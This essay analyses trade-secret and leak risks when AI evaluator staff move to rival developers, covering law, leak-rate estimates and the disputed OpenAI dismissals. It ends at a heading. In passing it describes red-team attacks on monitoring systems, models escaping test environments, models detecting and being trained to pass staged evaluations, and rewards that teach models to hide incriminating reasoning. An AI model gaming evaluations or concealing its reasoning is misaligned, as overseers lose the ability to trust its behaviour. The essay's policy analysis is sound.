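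**A reinforcement-learning recipe.** Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Everyone in the field knows that it can produce models that reason at length before they answer. A recipe specifies which tasks the developer chose, how it scored them, and how long it trained on each. Finding good settings takes many expensive experiments, and a rival with a similar model could use the results at once. Evaluators have a legitimate reason to ask about the recipe, because a badly chosen reward might teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning transcripts. An evaluator could later tell a rival that reinforcement learning works without revealing anything, but passing on the scoring scheme would disclose a trade secret.

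Lawyers sometimes call knowledge that an approach failed **negative know-how**. A rival that learns a method does not work can save the months and computing power it would have spent finding out. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck gives a likely example. He thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability.

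The current American wording favours protection because it covers all types of scientific and technical information, includes information with only potential value, and does not require the owner to be using it. An older American definition limited trade secrets to information in continuous business use, which would have excluded most information about failures. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of the law by judges, lawyers and scholars, dropped that limit. It covers any information a business can use that is valuable and secret enough to give the business an advantage.

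Secrets about what doesn't work are hard to separate from good judgement, though. A researcher who has watched several projects fail grows sceptical of similar ones, and a court order can't undo that. The scale at which a particular method stopped improving is specific enough to be a trade secret, while a feeling that a whole line of work is unpromising is general skill. It is harder to classify an ex-evaluator telling a new colleague "I wouldn't bother with that", because the remark reveals the result without giving any details.

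**A release date.** The older definition of a trade secret excluded one-off facts about a business, and gave the date for bringing out a new model as an example. Modern wording is broad enough that a developer could argue that a release date qualifies, since a rival that knew it could time its own launch to spoil the announcement. That argument would fail from launch day onwards. A confidentiality agreement protects the date more reliably, because the developer only has to show that the agreement covered it.

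A departing evaluator may know of an unpatched weakness in a developer's safeguards. In March 2026, a METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring systems by attacking them and found vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. A developer can hardly claim such a finding as its own know-how, so the contract has to settle who controls it. The finding is more useful to an attacker than to a competitor, but the American definition of a trade secret refers to anyone who could profit from the information, not only competitors. Whatever the finding's legal status, the better reason to keep it confidential is that someone could use the weakness to do harm. Once the developer fixes the weakness, the finding loses most of its value. The tester still knows what kind of attack that kind of monitor tends to miss, but this knowledge is general skill.

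**A safety incident.** Information about safety has no general exemption from trade-secret law. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that health, safety and environmental data Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency could be trade secrets under state law. A rival chemical company could have used that research. Knowing only that a model escaped from its test environment gives a rival no technique, and avoiding embarrassment is not obviously the kind of value the American definition requires. A full technical account of the escape is different, because it might describe how the developer trains and contains its agents.

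European law comes closer to protecting an embarrassing fact. According to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Union's trade secrets directive, information can have commercial value if its disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests. But protection should not extend to a disclosure that serves the public interest by revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity. That exception may not cover an accident in which nobody did anything wrong, though a developer would still have to show that the information met the rest of the definition of a trade secret.

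METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on unpublished evidence that included the company's internal tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its work. An evaluator who rebuilt those tests from memory for a rival would be using Anthropic's trade secrets. But learning from them to look for shortcuts that let a model pass without doing the task would be ordinary professional growth. Getting better at testing is part of an evaluator's job, so a rule against taking that skill elsewhere would amount to a ban on changing jobs.

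### How quickly the knowledge loses value

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time a technical insight stays valuable its *shelf life*. It ends when something better replaces the insight or other people discover it for themselves. Some insights give an advantage for only weeks, and others may do so for years.

Buck has tried to estimate the advantage of being an insider. He asked how far ahead a crystal ball would have to show him his own future knowledge to be as useful as a job at a frontier company. His answer was about two and a half months, close to the median answer from the company staff he had asked.

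He is not very sure of the figure, and it does not measure commercial value, because he was asking what would help him make AI go well. He already hears a good deal from friends inside the companies, so someone with fewer contacts would gain more from a job there. He also ranks details of alignment training as the most important thing insiders know and advances in algorithms and architecture as the least important. A rival developer would probably reverse that order.

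Some secrets have lasted much longer. Buck says OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run about seven months before releasing the model, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. He thinks competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner, which shortens the insiders' lead. He expects that lead to grow again if AI starts to speed up research dramatically and one company moves clearly ahead.

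According to RAND researchers, improvements in algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend still held, a rival that received all of a developer's algorithmic advances *m* months early would need only 2<sup>−*m*/8</sup> of the computing power it would otherwise need. A lead of two and a half months would save it about a fifth, and a lead of ten months would save more than half. A single hire could not plausibly bring savings this large, because these figures assume that the rival learns everything and had worked out none of it already.

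People disagree about how much of this knowledge rivals have already worked out. Buck believes AI companies have little "secret sauce", since models with downloadable weights are not far behind private ones despite having less computing power and worse data. He concedes that many of those models probably learned from the outputs of stronger ones, which would make their developers look more inventive than they are. One reader who replied to Buck had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from the public, and that far more information passes between companies than reaches everyone else. If so, a rival may already have heard much of what a departing evaluator could tell it.

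### Why memory is harder to police than files

A developer can restrict a file, record who opens it and demand its return. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over hardware secrets, and its allegations include a kept laptop and dozens of downloaded files. OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' trade secrets. Akhlaghi (2026), a lawyer who advises technology start-ups, uses the case to explain what workers may take with them, and writes that general knowledge is held in the mind, not in confidential paperwork or on a retained laptop. That is sensible advice about files, but it does not mean that an evaluator may use anything they remember, because both the Ninth Circuit and Goulding treat a memorised secret as a secret.

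That rule is hard to enforce because some insights are so compact that a person can pass them on in a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 observed that even the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A person can remember a short, general idea but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, and the idea is also more likely to work on another company's models.

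When people carry information in memory, there is no download for an investigator to find. They may also honestly forget where an idea came from, and someone who uses what they remember to avoid a dead end produces nothing that a former host could inspect for signs of copying.

The risk also depends on who hears the idea. RAND's researchers point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to act on it. Most people lack these, but a rival developer has all three and is also the employer most likely to want a former evaluator.

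Evaluators leave with less knowledge than engineers would. Another reader of Buck's post argued that people learn less from even full access to a company's internal information than from running their own experiments there. Evaluators mostly read documents and question the people who did the work. A former evaluator could tell a rival what a developer achieved, and perhaps roughly how, without being able to reproduce it.

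### The evaluator's own secrets

A person who leaves an evaluator for a developer also knows the evaluator's unpublished questions, its methods and what it tends to miss, all of which could help the new employer pass future tests.

Leaked questions are the most obvious problem. A developer could train on them deliberately, or a new employee's examples could end up in the training data by accident. In a test of dangerous skills, such as helping to make a weapon, a developer may want a low score and could train the model to refuse the leaked questions while still answering similar ones. In a test of behaviour, it could train the model to act well in the staged scenarios without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

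A former tester knows the evaluator's methods, including how many attempts it allows, what score it finds alarming, and which details make a scenario look artificial. That last point has become more important because models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated, as Drew reported for The Information in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested*. A developer might use this knowledge to make its own tests more realistic, but it could also help train a model to recognise the evaluator's tests, whether or not anyone intended that.

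Knowledge of an evaluator's blind spots probably stays useful longest. The evaluator can write new questions after someone leaves, but it may fail to check a certain kind of risk because it lacks staff, time or expertise, and a resignation doesn't fix that. The person who left knows which parts of a developer's work nobody is likely to examine closely.

The evaluator can have trade secrets of its own in this material. A nonprofit such as METR does not compete with developers, but the American definition depends on whether other people could profit from the information, and a developer facing a test clearly could. The American Law Institute's definition also extends beyond businesses to any "other enterprise". The evaluator still has to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and whatever it publishes is no longer secret. For example, METR has published its method for estimating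 the length of tasks AI agents can complete, so any developer may study it.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) proposes protecting the privacy of both evaluators and developers, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to do it. These could hide test questions from a developer while the test runs. Without them, a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to read the questions, so a former tester who joins it may reveal little new about questions the evaluator has already used. Encryption can't stop that person from sharing what they remember about the evaluator's plans and weaknesses.

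A developer may also hire an evaluator's employee to find and fix real problems, and on the next ordinary test the results can look the same as if the model had been coached. The evaluator can try to tell the two apart by testing the model on new kinds of scenarios, written by its remaining staff after the person left. Real fixes should improve the model's results on these scenarios much more than coaching on the old ones would.

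## How strong is the case that departing evaluators leak secrets?

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that evaluators' staff who had worked inside one company might later take its proprietary information to a rival. Developers and evaluators were negotiating the terms of embedded evaluation at the time. Reuters cited two anonymous people familiar with the talks, who mentioned no leak that had already happened. The companies' replies to Reuters were about who controls what evaluators publish, not about leaks by departing staff.

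A fear can be reasonable before anything has gone wrong. This one depends on five claims:

1. Evaluators see secrets that would be valuable to a rival developer.
2. Some evaluator staff go on to work for a rival.
3. Some of those people disclose or use what they know.
4. Leaks of this kind add materially to what rivals learn by other routes.
5. Existing duties of confidentiality do not deter them.

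If any of the five claims is false, the fear of leaks gives developers little reason to restrict evaluator staff further. The evidence is much stronger for some of the claims than for others.

### What evaluators see, and where they go next

The claim that evaluators see much that a rival would want was doubtful in 2023 but is much stronger now. OpenAI's list of what its outside assessors may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). METR's first assessment under that agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. According to Mowshowitz, METR may sample records of the model's attempts at its training tasks. Someone who reads enough of those records will learn what kinds of task OpenAI trains on and may be able to guess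 how it scores them, both of which a rival would want to know.

Evaluators' access still has large gaps. Anthropic does not share its architecture with METR because it sees a high risk that such information would leak. At OpenAI, assessors cannot read internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor there may know one training run in detail but miss the everyday conversations through which employees learn what other teams have tried. How much evaluators could leak therefore depends heavily on the access terms the developer sets.

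Evaluator staff sometimes join developers, as Korbak and Matthews did, and Balesni had joined OpenAI by 2026. But no public account describes the sequence that developers fear, in which someone reads one company's confidential records as an evaluator and then joins its competitor. Korbak comes closest, because he had worked at Anthropic before he joined Britain's AI Security Institute, but he most likely learned any Anthropic secrets he knew as an employee there. The six METR staff inside Anthropic had been there for less than two months by early December, so the people who know most have hardly had time to leave.

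A developer could also gain an evaluator's whole staff at once by buying the company. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### No leak on record

There appears to be no documented case of evaluator staff passing one developer's secrets to another, and no developer appears to have publicly accused a former evaluator of doing so. Companies do make such accusations publicly when staff move between them, as Apple's suit against OpenAI shows, so the lack of accusations against evaluators is not simply due to companies keeping these disputes quiet.

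A lack of known leaks is weak evidence that departing evaluators keep secrets, because so few people have made the move. Suppose, for illustration, that ten evaluators who knew a developer's secrets had joined its rivals, and that nobody had caught any of them leaking. If each mover leaks with probability *p*, the chance that none of the ten leaks is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. Ten moves without a leak would therefore be compatible with one mover in four leaking. This assumes that every leak would be noticed. If half of them went unnoticed, the true rate could be as high as 52%. The real number of such moves is probably smaller than ten.

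Without a record to go on, one can only consider motives, which could make leaks more or less likely. A person who leaves one developer for another often keeps shares in the first, and loses money if it falls behind. Evaluators have no such stake. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, which sensibly protects against bias but also removes a financial reason to guard that company's secrets after leaving. However, many evaluator staff chose their work because they worry about how fast AI is advancing, and giving a rival a better training method would speed it up.

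The same motive might make evaluators more willing to share safety techniques. An evaluator who has seen one company's excellent method for monitoring its agents could easily think that every company should have it, and could describe it to a new employer without feeling guilty, even if the first company regards it as a trade secret. If evaluators leak anything, this seems the most likely kind of leak, and it would probably do the public more good than harm.

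### Far more people leave developers

Developers often lose staff to each other. Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026) lists 43 publicly reported moves by 38 researchers among seven companies between February 2025 and August 2026. Twelve of the moves were from OpenAI to Meta, ten of them in June and July 2025. Anthropic hired five researchers from Google DeepMind in June 2026. Software assembled the list from news reports, so it is probably incomplete, and some entries rest on one source.

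Multiplying four numbers gives a rough comparison of the two routes: the number of people with access, the share of them who leave each year, the share of leavers who join a rival, and the probability that someone who joins a rival discloses or uses a secret. The figures in the table are illustrative assumptions. Nobody has measured the probability of disclosure or use for either group.

| | People with access | Leave each year | Of those, join a rival | Of those, disclose or use a secret | Transfers a year |
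|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside one developer | 6 | 25% | 50% | 5% | 0.04 |
| That developer's own staff | 2,000 | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 |

On these assumptions, the six evaluators would produce about one transfer every 27 years, while the developer's own staff would produce five every year, or roughly 130 times as many. The estimate overstates the risk from evaluators in one respect, because it is based on half of the leavers joining a rival, whereas in practice some would join the company they had been examining.

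The gap remains even if some of the inputs are well off. At these exit rates, only 0.75 of the six evaluators would join a rival in an average year, so the evaluators would produce fewer than one transfer a year even if every mover leaked. If only 200 of the developer's 2,000 employees know anything that a competitor would pay for, they would still account for 0.5 transfers a year, 13 times the evaluators' original figure. An estimate that drops the assumed 2,000 and uses only the moves that Keenable found, about 27 a year across the seven companies, would give about 1.4 transfers a year at a 5% chance of disclosure.

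Counting transfers also gives each one the same value. This probably overstates evaluators' importance as a source of leaks, because an engineer can rebuild far more from memory than an evaluator can.

Secrets also escape when friends at different companies talk and when sources talk to reporters. An evaluator can leak secrets even if nobody leaves, if someone breaks into its computers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models and ran up charges on METR's account. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A successful intruder would get documents, which hold far more detail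 than a former employee's memory.

### One evaluator, several developers

The arithmetic so far assumes that each evaluator knows the secrets of one company, but an evaluator that works for the whole industry may know the secrets of several. Four developers contributed non-public information to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR often works for different companies at the same time. According to METR's *Updates*, it published a review of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October, an attack on OpenAI's monitoring systems on 22 October, and another review of Anthropic's report on 5 November.

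If a member of METR's staff knew secrets from all four companies and joined one of them, that person would bring the secrets of the other three. The estimate for six evaluators would then triple to about 0.11 transfers a year. If all 25 of METR's technical staff had the same knowledge, it would be about 0.47. That is no longer negligible, but it is about a tenth of the five transfers a year in the illustration for a single developer's employees.

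METR does not let all its staff see everything. After the three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, METR (2026) gave the full 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to only some of its staff. It has not said how many individuals have read the records of more than one developer. Some developers' employees also have broad knowledge. Barret Zoph, for example, went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab, back to OpenAI, and then to Google DeepMind within the period that Keenable covers.

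Still, a leak from someone who had compared several companies could be worth more than a separate leak from each of them. A researcher whose company tried a method and failed can't tell whether the method or the attempt was at fault, but an evaluator who has seen three companies try it can. This advantage, which the arithmetic leaves out, is the best reason to think that a departing evaluator might matter more than a departing engineer.

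Developers could also respond differently to a leak by an evaluator. A developer that loses a secret when an engineer resigns still has to hire engineers, but it can stop inviting evaluators. Reuters reported that when METR and Redwood published their account of the Hugging Face incident, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders had affected their judgement about what to write and redact. One proven leak could lead developers to end access for every evaluator, including those that had done nothing wrong. Evaluators therefore have good reason to worry about leaks and try to prevent them, even though the numbers suggest that leaks are unlikely.

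### Whether existing duties deter leaks

Evaluators already work under confidentiality terms, which normally still bind people who change jobs. OpenAI, for example, publishes an outline of its terms for outside testers. Evaluators also take their own precautions. According to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026), METR staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. They also log slips and near-misses and review each one.

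METR does not appear to have published a count of those slips. Most are presumably trivial, such as naming a company to a colleague who already knew, and the log is a sign that METR takes secrecy seriously. But it also shows that even careful people let things out by accident. Threats of legal action work on people who weigh the consequences beforehand, which people don't do when they let something slip in conversation. Existing duties therefore probably deter deliberate disclosure fairly well but accidental disclosure poorly.

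Evaluators also have less incentive to keep secrets after they leave. A METR employee who talks carelessly puts METR's access at risk and has colleagues who will point it out. If the same person moves to a rival developer, their new colleagues would benefit from hearing more. Leaking could still damage their reputation in a small field, which gives some protection, but only if somebody finds out.

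### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

The closest recorded case to a leak involving evaluators is an accusation OpenAI made against its own staff. Around 1 October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The background was an argument about how models reason. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang and others, on the value of reading a model's chain of thought to see what it is doing. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and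 by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, had wanted to be sure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

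On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of giving information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher, and Balesni says that the investigators named Greenblatt. On the phones, the investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

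By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property (The Indian Express (2026)). Wang's case had little to do with evaluators. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had no objection to the access itself.

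All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to Financial Express, they wrote that OpenAI had been making up its internal rules as the Hugging Face investigation went along, that Korbak believed he was acting within them, and that Balesni kept his managers informed. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors and to set out clearly how employees may work with them. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Greenblatt denies he was a source for The Information and says he never gives confidential information to reporters. METR has since hired him.

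OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that the company agreed with the letter about keeping models' reasoning visible, and that it would still bring in outside assessors. They gave no details, saying that employment matters are private. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

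Neither side has published evidence that would settle whether the three researchers leaked, broke rules without leaking, or did neither. Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. In 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the company used a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not legally or decently make public.

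Even if OpenAI is right, this leak differs from the one developers told evaluators they feared. The people accused of passing on information were OpenAI's own employees, and any information went to an outside safety researcher. Two of the employees had previously worked for evaluators, but OpenAI has not accused them of bringing anyone else's secrets with them. Greenblatt went on to a nonprofit, where he has no models to improve. If he or anyone else was The Information's source, rivals would have gained mainly through the press, and all of them would have learned the secret at once.

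The case bears on how well existing duties work, but the accusation is disputed, so it can't support much of a conclusion either way. If the accusation is true, employees leaked despite an employment contract, a security department and a great deal to lose, and evaluators under weaker supervision might do the same. How OpenAI investigated is clearer. It could ask to see the researchers' phones because they worked for it, but it still has not publicly substantiated its accusation. If a former evaluator had gone to work for Google, OpenAI would have had to sue before it could demand anything from that person.

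The dismissals may also have changed how developers' employees treat evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Evaluators rely on such conversations to find problems that nobody has written down, so trying to stop leaks can make evaluation worse even if the rules for evaluators stay the same.

### Secrecy as a reason to limit scrutiny

A rule that a developer makes to keep its secrets from rivals can also help it avoid bad publicity. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers consider crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Brundage and colleagues start from the problem that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Each category of information that a developer withholds leaves that problem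 partly unsolved.

The fear that departing staff will leak secrets was never a good argument for giving developers strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Such control might keep a secret out of a report, but it does not stop a former evaluator from sharing it with new colleagues at another company. According to Reuters' two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking this control as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that the account described all its negotiations, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The terms Anthropic announced with METR ten days later allow narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public, but no veto over findings, NDTV reported.

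Under its November terms, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for "IP protection" and in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Approving the team addresses the risk from departing staff, since OpenAI can turn away someone who seems likely to join a competitor, but it could also turn away a tough critic.

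Secrecy seems a weaker justification for OpenAI choosing which employees Apollo may talk to. If an employee not on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An approved engineer may know just as many secrets as an unapproved one, but the unapproved one is more likely to bring up something the company would not have mentioned. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees tell an outsider what the outsider has missed. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

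Anthropic competes with OpenAI for the same customers and researchers, yet it gives METR's team there roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, with a few exclusions. If Anthropic can accept that exposure, commercial secrecy alone does not explain why OpenAI needs much tighter limits. The comparison is not conclusive, because METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for a year and earned some trust, and Anthropic also gives its newer evaluators much less access.

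Architecture is the hardest case, because whether a future model will write out its reasoning, and so let people check it, depends partly on a design that developers guard more closely than almost anything else. Evaluators can partly get round this secrecy by testing the model itself. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether reasoning relevant to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or controls, would be detectable. The team can do this with existing models and checkpoints, without a full account of their design. But these tests could not show whether OpenAI planned to make the next model's reasoning harder to read, which is what Balesni and Korbak were worried about.

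## What trade-secret law and employment contracts can do

Suppose that Ruth works for an evaluator, which sends her to Developer A for four months. She reads A's training records, questions its engineers and learns how it scores the tasks in its reinforcement-learning runs. She then resigns, and three months later joins Developer B, a competitor. Everyone involved is in California, where METR and several frontier developers have their offices. A has a weak legal case if she takes only what she remembers, and a strong one if she has also copied some of A's files to a personal account.

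### Who has promised what to whom

Ruth has an employment contract with the evaluator, and the evaluator has an engagement contract with A that sets the terms of the visit, but Ruth and A may have no contract with each other. A developer's own engineers sign a contract with the developer, and breach of that contract is the developer's simplest claim against them. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, the first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) was that he had broken the confidentiality agreement he signed as an employee. A cannot make that claim against Ruth unless she also signed an agreement with A.

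Engagement contracts deal with this by extending the duty of confidentiality to the people who handle the information. For example, under Anthropic's standard terms for suppliers, the *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), a supplier may share Anthropic's confidential information only with people who need it and are legally bound to keep it confidential. The supplier must hold them to the same limits on disclosure and use that it has accepted. It may not share the information with other providers of large language models without Anthropic's consent. Staff who handle the information must sign confidentiality agreements and lose their access once they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality continues after the contract ends.

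There is no evidence that evaluators sign these terms, and some clauses would suit them badly. Work that a supplier delivers becomes Anthropic's property and confidential information, so an evaluator that accepted the document unchanged could not freely publish its findings. The clauses on passing down confidentiality obligations are more ordinary, and an evaluator's contract probably contains something like them.

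Anthropic's terms cap most liability at the total price of the contract, but not liability for a breach of confidentiality. A supplier that leaked could owe Anthropic whatever the leak cost, which might be far more than a nonprofit owns. That gives an evaluator a strong reason to supervise its staff while it employs them. The liability protects A less after Ruth leaves, because under these terms a supplier answers for its employees and agents, and Ruth was neither when she talked to B. If the evaluator had properly bound her to confidentiality before she left, it could argue that it had kept its promise.

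The same terms partly address the risk that a rival buys the evaluator. A supplier must notify Anthropic within 30 days after it changes owners, but the new owner may already have the files by then. Anthropic can end the contract at any time, but the new owner's staff would still know whatever they had read.

A can avoid depending on this chain of contracts by having every visitor sign a promise directly to A. It can also insist that the evaluator's contracts with its staff give A a right to enforce them. Without either, A can still sue for misappropriation under the trade-secret provisions of the U.S. Code, which do not require a contract between the owner of the secret and the person responsible.

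| Who sues | Whom | On what ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Ruth | Trade-secret law; contract only if she signed with A | Showing that she took, disclosed or used a secret |
| Developer A | The evaluator | Breach of the engagement contract | Ruth had already left; the evaluator may have little money |
| Developer A | Developer B | Trade-secret law | Showing what B itself did and knew |
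| The evaluator | Ruth | Breach of her employment contract | Putting a price on the evaluator's own loss |

California's trade-secret act narrows A's choices further, because it displaces most other civil claims based on the same facts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California was inclined to reject an unfair-competition claim for that reason in a tentative ruling in xAI's suit against OpenAI. The act does not displace claims for breach of contract, so a contract is probably A's only real protection for facts that are confidential but too minor to be trade secrets. A may not have such a contract with Ruth.

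### What A must prove if Ruth takes no files

A has to describe its secret in enough detail for Ruth and B to respond, and "our reinforcement-learning know-how" is too vague. A also has to show that rivals could not easily have worked the secret out by lawful means. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against XP Power on this point. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors that XP had to prove it could have discovered or reverse-engineered the claimed secrets lawfully. Placing this burden on the secret's owner matters a great deal in AI, where several companies often reach similar methods within months of each other.

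A must then show that it took reasonable measures to protect this particular secret. A general security programme may not be enough. In its defence against Apple's suit over hardware secrets, OpenAI argues that Apple has described its security in general terms without saying how it protected the information in dispute. It also argues that Apple encouraged staff to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts and failed to cut off a departing engineer's access to a document store, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. No judge has ruled on those arguments yet, but A can expect B's lawyers to make similar ones. They would ask whether A logged what Ruth opened, told her which records were secret and closed her accounts on the day she left.

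The third thing to prove is misappropriation. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets*, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not independent discovery or reverse engineering. A person also misappropriates a secret by disclosing or using it without consent after learning it under a duty to keep it secret.

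Ruth learned A's scoring scheme with A's permission, so she did nothing wrong by acquiring it. She would commit misappropriation only by telling B about it or using it at B. Even if she signed nothing with A, a duty to keep the scheme secret can arise from the circumstances in which she learned it, and an evaluator reading confidential records under an engagement contract is a good example.

Knowing a secret while working for a competitor is not an offence. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes Judge Rita Lin, who heard both of xAI's cases: "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation." A California appeal court took the same position in *Silvaco v Intel* (2010). A loses if it can prove only that Ruth knows the scheme and that B hired her.

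### What A must prove about B

To win against B, A must show that B acquired or used the secret and knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a breach of duty. A can give B some of that knowledge by writing to B when A learns of the hire, describing Ruth's obligations without disclosing the secret. After such a letter, B could hardly plead ignorance if Ruth then gave it A's scheme, but the letter does not prove that she did.

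xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how far short of this a plaintiff can fall. Eight of xAI's engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. xAI alleged that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code and other material while they were negotiating their new jobs. It pointed out that the departing staff had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal. Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the complaint described what employees did before they joined OpenAI, and not what OpenAI did. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the material, built anything with it, or made a job conditional on getting it.

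xAI tried again, this time concentrating on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had built its Grok 4 model. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin answered that asking candidates about earlier work is routine, and that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they did it. On 15 June she dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot refile the same claims. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports her view that further amendment would be "futile". xAI has since appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

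On that reasoning, B may ask Ruth at interview what she worked on at the evaluator and how she approached it. Asking her to describe A's training setup would be much riskier for B. Apple alleges similar conduct by OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Yew Tan, a former Apple vice president. It says he used Apple's internal code names in interviews and encouraged candidates to bring confidential parts to "show and tell" sessions. Akhlaghi thinks this allegation makes Apple's suit unusual, because a company that arranges to receive secrets is directly liable for the misappropriation. In its own suit, xAI could not show that OpenAI had asked for anything.

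B could also be liable for what Ruth does as its employee, even if her managers know nothing about it. xAI made that argument too. Lin rejected it, partly because the alleged taking happened before OpenAI employed anyone accused of it, as Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reports. If Ruth has no files, any wrong she commits will probably happen while she is doing B's work, so the theory fits her better than it fitted Li. A would still have to prove that she used the secret at B.

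### How to prove that a model contains a secret

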